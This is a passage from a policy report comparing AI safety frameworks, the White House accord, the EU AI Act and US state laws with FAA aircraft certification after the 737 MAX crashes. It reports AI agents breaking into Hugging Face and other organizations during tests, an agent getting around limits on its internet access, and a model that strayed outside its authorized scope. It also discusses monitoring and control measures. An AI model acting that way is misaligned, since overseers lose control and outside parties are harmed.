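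On October 29, 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it, and all 189 people aboard died. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and all 157 people aboard died.

The rule against catastrophic single failures should have ruled out this design. However, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major". Boeing expected pilots to recognize the problem and correct it quickly, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. The assumption of a quick response relaxed the safety target from one failure in a billion flight hours to one in 100,000, and the ban on single failures no longer applied.

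Boeing had evidence that the assumption might be wrong. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, and noted that Boeing had no legal duty to do so. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so a failure rate that looks precise can depend on a guess about what people will do.

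### When company employees act for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so the law allows it to delegate some of the work. Boeing has an internal unit whose members decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of a design comply with the rules. They know the planes in detail, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

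Boeing also shaped what the FAA heard about MCAS. In 2013 its employees agreed to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A member of the unit acting for the FAA approved the plan. In 2015 another member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing left the design unchanged.

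In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, that could push the nose down more strongly at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the stronger version. The inspector general also found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

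The FAA also missed opportunities. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the engines and other changes. The House investigators found that FAA offices shared information poorly and that managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor. A 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

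The FAA was also slow to use its powers after that crash. In November 2018 it issued an emergency airworthiness directive that added instructions for pilots but let the planes keep flying. An internal analysis the following month estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

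### What changed after the crashes

In November 2020, another directive required airlines to install redesigned software before flying the MAX again. The new MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate repeatedly.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Without this requirement, Boeing had been able to keep its simulator result to itself. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law provides penalties for managers who interfere with them.

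The FAA has added further protections. Its *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a 2022 policy that requires manufacturers to investigate alleged interference and report the results. Employees acting for the agency may speak to its officials at any time. A separate FAA rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), requires companies with production certificates to maintain a formal system for finding and reducing risks.

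Manufacturers still employ the people who do the delegated work. Two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rule for changed versions of existing aircraft, under which Boeing had certified the MAX.

Taking work back from the company has not always solved the problem. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019, so the agency itself was responsible for certifying the Alaska Airlines plane that left the factory without its bolts. In 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates, alternating weeks with government inspectors, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*.

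AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found comparable results from the two groups, and the FAA restored Boeing's authority on July 20, 2026. The review compared inspections of finished planes, so it did not test whether Boeing's employees would challenge a dangerous design before the FAA approved it.

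## Do AI companies' own safety frameworks bind them to anything?

An AI company with a safety framework writes the standards, runs the tests and decides whether its own model passes. Boeing's employees can approve parts of an aircraft for the FAA, but the FAA writes the standards and can take back the approval work. AI companies began writing their frameworks as voluntary promises. California now requires large developers to publish one, but they can still revise it.

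In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. The frameworks share a basic design. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company promises to add safeguards if a model has that ability.

### How the three main frameworks work

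The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
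| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Danger levels | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" in three areas, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks | "Critical" levels, with lower "Tracked" levels as an earlier warning |
| Main promise | Keep up specific protections and publish regular risk reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A safety case before wide release |
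| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Management, on the advice of an internal group | An internal governance body |

If Anthropic has a new model that is good at biology, its staff must judge whether the model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If it could, Anthropic promises protections that it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers), red-teaming (in which testers try to break the safeguards), and payments to outsiders who find a way through.

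Anthropic does not commit in advance to particular tests for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks the science is too immature. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the next threshold, but the company dropped that figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the margin should be. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But in its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that such judgments were getting harder and were "more subjective than we would like".

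The people who make these judgments all work for, or answer to, the company that wants to release the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's internal advisory group can only make recommendations. Google DeepMind comes closest to a formal approval process. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, describes an internal body that must approve a safety case before the company releases a model widely. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A drug company also has to make a case for its product, but to an outside regulator.

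Companies also control what their frameworks say. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

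Some revisions make a framework stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version, added the Tracked levels and raised the security standard against misuse. Other revisions are harder to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. Under the revision, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was constant or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim. Still, Anthropic was able to change its own threshold, whereas a drug company cannot redefine an unacceptable side effect while it is testing the drug.

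### A safety method or only a result?

Anthropic's framework comes closest to requiring a particular safety method. For the first weapons threshold, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, a system it built to block dangerous requests. It adds that "specifics may change", provided the replacement is at least as robust.

Aircraft makers have similar freedom over software standards, but they must persuade the FAA that an alternative is good enough, whereas Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

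For more dangerous models, Anthropic mostly describes the result it wants. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that the model will not lead to catastrophe. Earlier versions of its framework listed controls for future models, but Anthropic came to see such lists as too rigid. Its own plans for automated research name some methods, though, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models.

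OpenAI's framework leaves similar room for judgment. A critique of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supported the general direction of the framework's safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Google DeepMind also requires a result, since its staff must show in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

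Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework contained an unusually firm commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a promise to pause development and release if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model, or even store one, only if the model's abilities were far enough from the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause.

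Anthropic argued that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping alone. If it paused for six months to improve its safeguards while three rivals kept selling models with weaker ones, the public would face much the same danger. The least careful company would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it does not commit to taking the second group of measures if its rivals don't.

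In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who had joined Anthropic because of the pledge, for example, could not get those years back. If the company can withdraw a promise when competition makes it a disadvantage, outsiders should also be cautious about relying on the promises that replace it.

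Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger either commitment unless it also met that definition.

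The first commitment may rarely apply. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead.

The rewrite did add duties to produce safety evidence. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. Each report must give test results, discuss how well the safeguards work, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic now promises to tell the public more than before, but it commits to stopping in fewer cases.

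Anthropic's argument about competition is also an argument for regulation. The company writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

### Why companies held back in 2026

Companies slowed down several times in 2026, but a framework clearly played a part in only one of those decisions. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On August 18, it announced that it had slowed the scaling of its models. This included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold.

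OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in July. In that incident, the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The framework probably influenced the decision, because it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

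OpenAI then made one safety method compulsory for its most capable training runs. It now monitors them token by token (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). This takes roughly 20 percent more computing power. The company told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, but its existing framework had not ensured that somebody was watching.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing.

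OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributed the decision to an agent that got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused after something had already gone wrong.

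OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, is a better example of testing before harm occurs. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had abandoned a public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

It is harder to say whether the framework stopped that release. The problem was how the model tended to behave, and the High and Critical levels measure capabilities. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misaligned behavior in highly capable models, so it may have contributed. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, since it had just had a summer of security incidents and was about to sign a safety accord at the White House.

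Anthropic's first pause of this kind also followed security failures. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a late-August post, it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

On November 30 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay,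 in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted better alignment and stronger security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it.

Anthropic's framework allowed this delay but does not appear to have required it. Amodei described a recent decision to demand a higher standard, and did not say that a model had crossed a threshold. The delay is evidence against the fear that no company will slow down on its own. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it accepted a delay that Amodei considered very substantial in such a close race.

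Outsiders disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that the company sometimes accepts short-term costs to do the right thing, but that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. At the time, Anthropic also faced demands in Congress for a ban on the most advanced AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that people should judge the company by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he said the only bill its lobbyists had promoted would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models.

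### Who checks whether companies comply?

Much outside scrutiny, including METR's comparison and the Future of Life Institute's grades, concerns what companies promise, so a company can get a good grade for a good plan that it later fails to follow.

Anthropic has published a review of its own compliance. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
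- It replaced a test of how well models work on their own without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, so the tests could have understated the danger.
- It did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them. But in three of the four cases, its response included changing or clarifying the policy. After the late tests, for example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality work. That may be right, but a company with an outside regulator would have had to ask for the extension.

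The current policy provides for more outside checking. Roughly once a year, Anthropic must pay a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic must also seek an outside opinion on a risk report if the model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

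Employees may be better placed to notice a broken promise. At least 200 of them must receive each risk report unredacted, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. A complaint can reach the board, but no regulator has to act on it.

This may change as states start to enforce laws that require published frameworks. But companies are already separating their legal duties from their wider promises. Anthropic handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. A company may therefore break one of these additional promises without breaking any law.

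### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a joint accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

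The effect of such promises is hard to measure. In an earlier agreement, from 2023, the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to promise security testing, information sharing and other measures. A year later, MIT Technology Review found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on public reporting of what models could do, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. It was unclear whether companies had acted because of the agreement. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises, only some explicitly said yes.

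The new accord at least has dates. On December 3 the White House announced a timetable after meeting the companies, as Reuters reported:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

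The companies set the standards themselves. Under the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they will meet to "establish standards and best practices". Auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and would then check companies against rules the industry had written. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write.

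Duball reported that the White House had announced no way of enforcing the accord when the companies signed it. The December timetable also had no stated penalty, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary the next day. A company that misses a deadline may face bad publicity or an angry president, but the accord does not stop it from releasing its next model.

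## What does the EU AI Act require before a general-purpose model is released?

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of what American companies only promise to do. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to fine developers that fail to comply. But a developer can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval.

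### Which models carry "systemic risk"

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission uses the term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equal impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to the current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission is reviewing the EU figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

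The "provider", usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is harmless despite meeting the threshold, but it has to convince the Commission. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Providers that let anyone download a model are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk.

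Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- Test the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and have people try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
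- Protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

Article 55 does not set a maximum level of risk or name any safeguards. Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research center, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

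### One model's path through the code

Suppose a company is training a model that will pass the threshold, and it wants to release the model on June 1. If it has signed the code, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, it faces these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission about the model | Within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold |
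| Adopt a safety framework | Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of adopting it |
| Assess the risks and decide whether they are acceptable | Before release |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |

The framework resembles the ones that companies already write. After writing it, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks that its own model might create. For each risk, the company describes how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

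Under the code, other people should be able to reproduce the results of these tests, and the results should hold outside the test setting. Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, as a determined criminal would, and guard against the model hiding what it can do. Interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that the science of testing cannot yet reliably produce results that hold in real use.

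Next, the company decides whether each risk is acceptable. It must define measurable danger levels, usually in terms of what the model can do, and leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. The code gives no figure for either, so the company chooses its own and explains them to the AI Office. In aviation, the FAA sets the limits that aircraft makers must meet.

A company that signs the code promises not to go ahead if it finds a risk unacceptable. It can add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict who may use the model, or hold it back. The promise covers development as well as release, so it is broader than what remains in Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic has signed the code, so it is still committed to stopping if it judges for itself that a risk is unacceptable.

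The company chooses the safeguards too. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists several that the code suggests, including filtering the training data, making the model's step-by-step reasoning visible, and opening access in stages. The code requires safeguards to be appropriate and to withstand attempts to defeat them, but it doesn't require any particular one.

### Outside evaluators, with exceptions

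The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the code's process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

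The second exception is understandable, because few organizations can test whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. But it also means that a shortage of evaluators doesn't stop a release. If a manufacturer told the FAA that it couldn't find an independent laboratory to test a new airliner's engines, the FAA would not let the airliner carry passengers.

An unfavorable report from an outside evaluator doesn't stop a release either. The company has to include any such report in its submission to the AI Office, and explain why if it used no outside evaluator.

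### The company may release without an answer

The model report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change its mind. The AI Office sees more of the report than the public does, because its copy is redacted only where national security law requires it.

The company must submit the report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, about three weeks after release, if it immediately supplies a shorter interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

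Neither the Act nor the code requires the company to wait for a reply from the AI Office before releasing its model. The office may receive the company's report on release day, although it will usually have known about the model for some time from the earlier notice and framework. By contrast, even the American rule on new ingredients in dietary supplements gives officials 75 days to read the safety information before the product goes on sale.

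The EU can therefore block a frontier model, but the model does not need its approval before release. The EU is still in a much stronger position than the FDA was with ephedra, because providers must gather evidence before release and the Commission can demand to see it. Companies also don't have to wait for an office with few staff to examine many models. But if the office finds a serious flaw in the report, people will already be using the product.

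### What "state of the art" can make a company do

The Act uses the phrase "state of the art" for testing but not in its duty to reduce risks. The code similarly requires a state-of-the-art framework and tests that are at least state of the art, but only "appropriate" safeguards. The code defines the state of the art as the leading edge of research and technology, ahead of what providers already accept as best practice.

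Suppose researchers prove that removing certain virology papers from the training data makes a model much less useful to a terrorist, with few drawbacks. A company that already blocks dangerous questions with classifiers, and considers the remaining risk acceptable, could keep training on those papers. But if researchers invent a more reliable test for this danger, the company would have to use that test or something equally good once the test counted as state of the art. The Act is therefore better at forcing companies to produce safety evidence than at forcing them to adopt safety methods. It also leaves room for argument, because it doesn't specify who decides when a new test has become state of the art.

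The EU could still push companies toward a newly proven safeguard. According to the European Commission, the AI Office must review the code at least every two years. The drafters could add the safeguard then, though a company that disliked the change could stop following the code. European standards bodies could also include the safeguard in a "harmonized standard", a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers.

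If the standards bodies don't produce a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications". A company that doesn't follow them must show that its alternative is at least as good. This comes close to aviation's means of compliance. For now, signatories rely on the code of practice, which lets them choose their own safeguards.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Signing the code does not change a company's legal duties, but it gives the company an accepted way to show that it has met them. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

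The Commission's list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta and the other companies that did not sign the code still have to obey Article 55. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission has suggested that they compare their measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and it has warned that they may receive more requests for information. But Meta, like OpenAI, does not need permission to release a model.

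### What the Commission can do once a model is out

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The table shows each power and what the Commission had publicly done with it by December 6, 2026.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Known use |
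|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider is complying | Several requests |
| Evaluate the model itself | If the information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Require safeguards | If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None |
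| Fine the provider | For deliberate or negligent breaches | None |

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" safeguards or withdrawals. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

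The Commission's power to require safeguards is the Act's most direct way to make a particular company adopt a safety method. But the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern, so it is up to officials to act. An order would also bind only the company that received it, unlike an FAA airworthiness directive.

An order to stop using an AI system in the EU could hurt a company more than a fine, according to Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam. Quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he expected the Commission to issue more corrective orders than big fines in the first year.

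The Commission is also trying to rely less on what companies tell it. The AI Office was gaining 38 more staff as enforcement began, according to an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. The Commission has drafted rules for choosing independent experts for its evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

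Employees can send the AI Office anonymous reports, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file formal complaints. The general complaints form does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so ordinary users can't use it to report a company they suspect of skipping its safety tests.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission began with binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first to August 29, 2026. In some requests, the Commission asked providers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitored their models after release. It did not name these providers, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission sent other requests to more than 30 companies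 that had not published summaries of their training data.

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's break-ins by the companies' models before making them public, according to a Reuters report in Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about the break-ins.

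On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the replies had arrived on November 24. Bloomberg added that the investigations could worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

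### Does the Act cover a model before release?

Any case over the break-ins may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet under Article 55, providers must address risks that come from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, explained that the dispute arose because both incidents happened during tests.

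A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the break-ins showed a failure to assess risk during internal research.

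Under the official's argument, developers would have a reason to contain their models, but only because they could be penalized if one escaped. The argument would not give the AI Office the right to inspect a test before something went wrong. The FDA, by contrast, can stop a company's first test of a drug on people.

A company may also use a finished model internally for months before selling it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), purely internal use can be exempt, but only for models without systemic risk. The Act therefore appears to cover frontier models even when a company only uses them internally. However, its definition of putting an AI system into service for a company's own use refers to use "in the Union", so a developer that uses a new model only in its California offices could argue that the Act does not yet apply.

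### Self-assessment for high-risk systems

The Act's premarket regime covers "high-risk" AI systems, not frontier models as such. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, a company must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The company then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles sold in Europe.

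In most cases the company does the assessment itself. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including employment, education and policing, no outside assessor is involved. For example, a company that makes software for ranking job applicants checks its own product, declares that it complies and accepts legal responsibility for that declaration. It must do this before it can legally sell the software, but no official has to approve the result.

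Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception. A company can assess its own biometric system only if it fully follows a harmonized standard. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a "notified body", an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. Companies that want to avoid an outside assessment therefore have a reason to follow the standard, much as aircraft makers have a reason to follow DO-178C. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for those products, which often involves an outside body.

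This regime was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for the listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028. The Commission can later require outside assessment in the seven self-assessed areas, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

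## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

California has made it illegal for a large AI developer to ignore its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in January 2027. None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model or to give the model any specific safeguard.

California's law is SB 53, New York's is the RAISE Act and Illinois's is SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they set a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. That includes every major frontier developer in the world,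 and none can avoid the laws by moving elsewhere.

The California and Illinois details below come from the statutes, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York details come mainly from the legislation trackers PolicyRisk (*New York S 8828*) and BillTrack50, and from the law firm Davis Polk.

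| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; rewritten version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
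| Due by release | Public report on the model and its risks | Public report | Public report on the model and its risks |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
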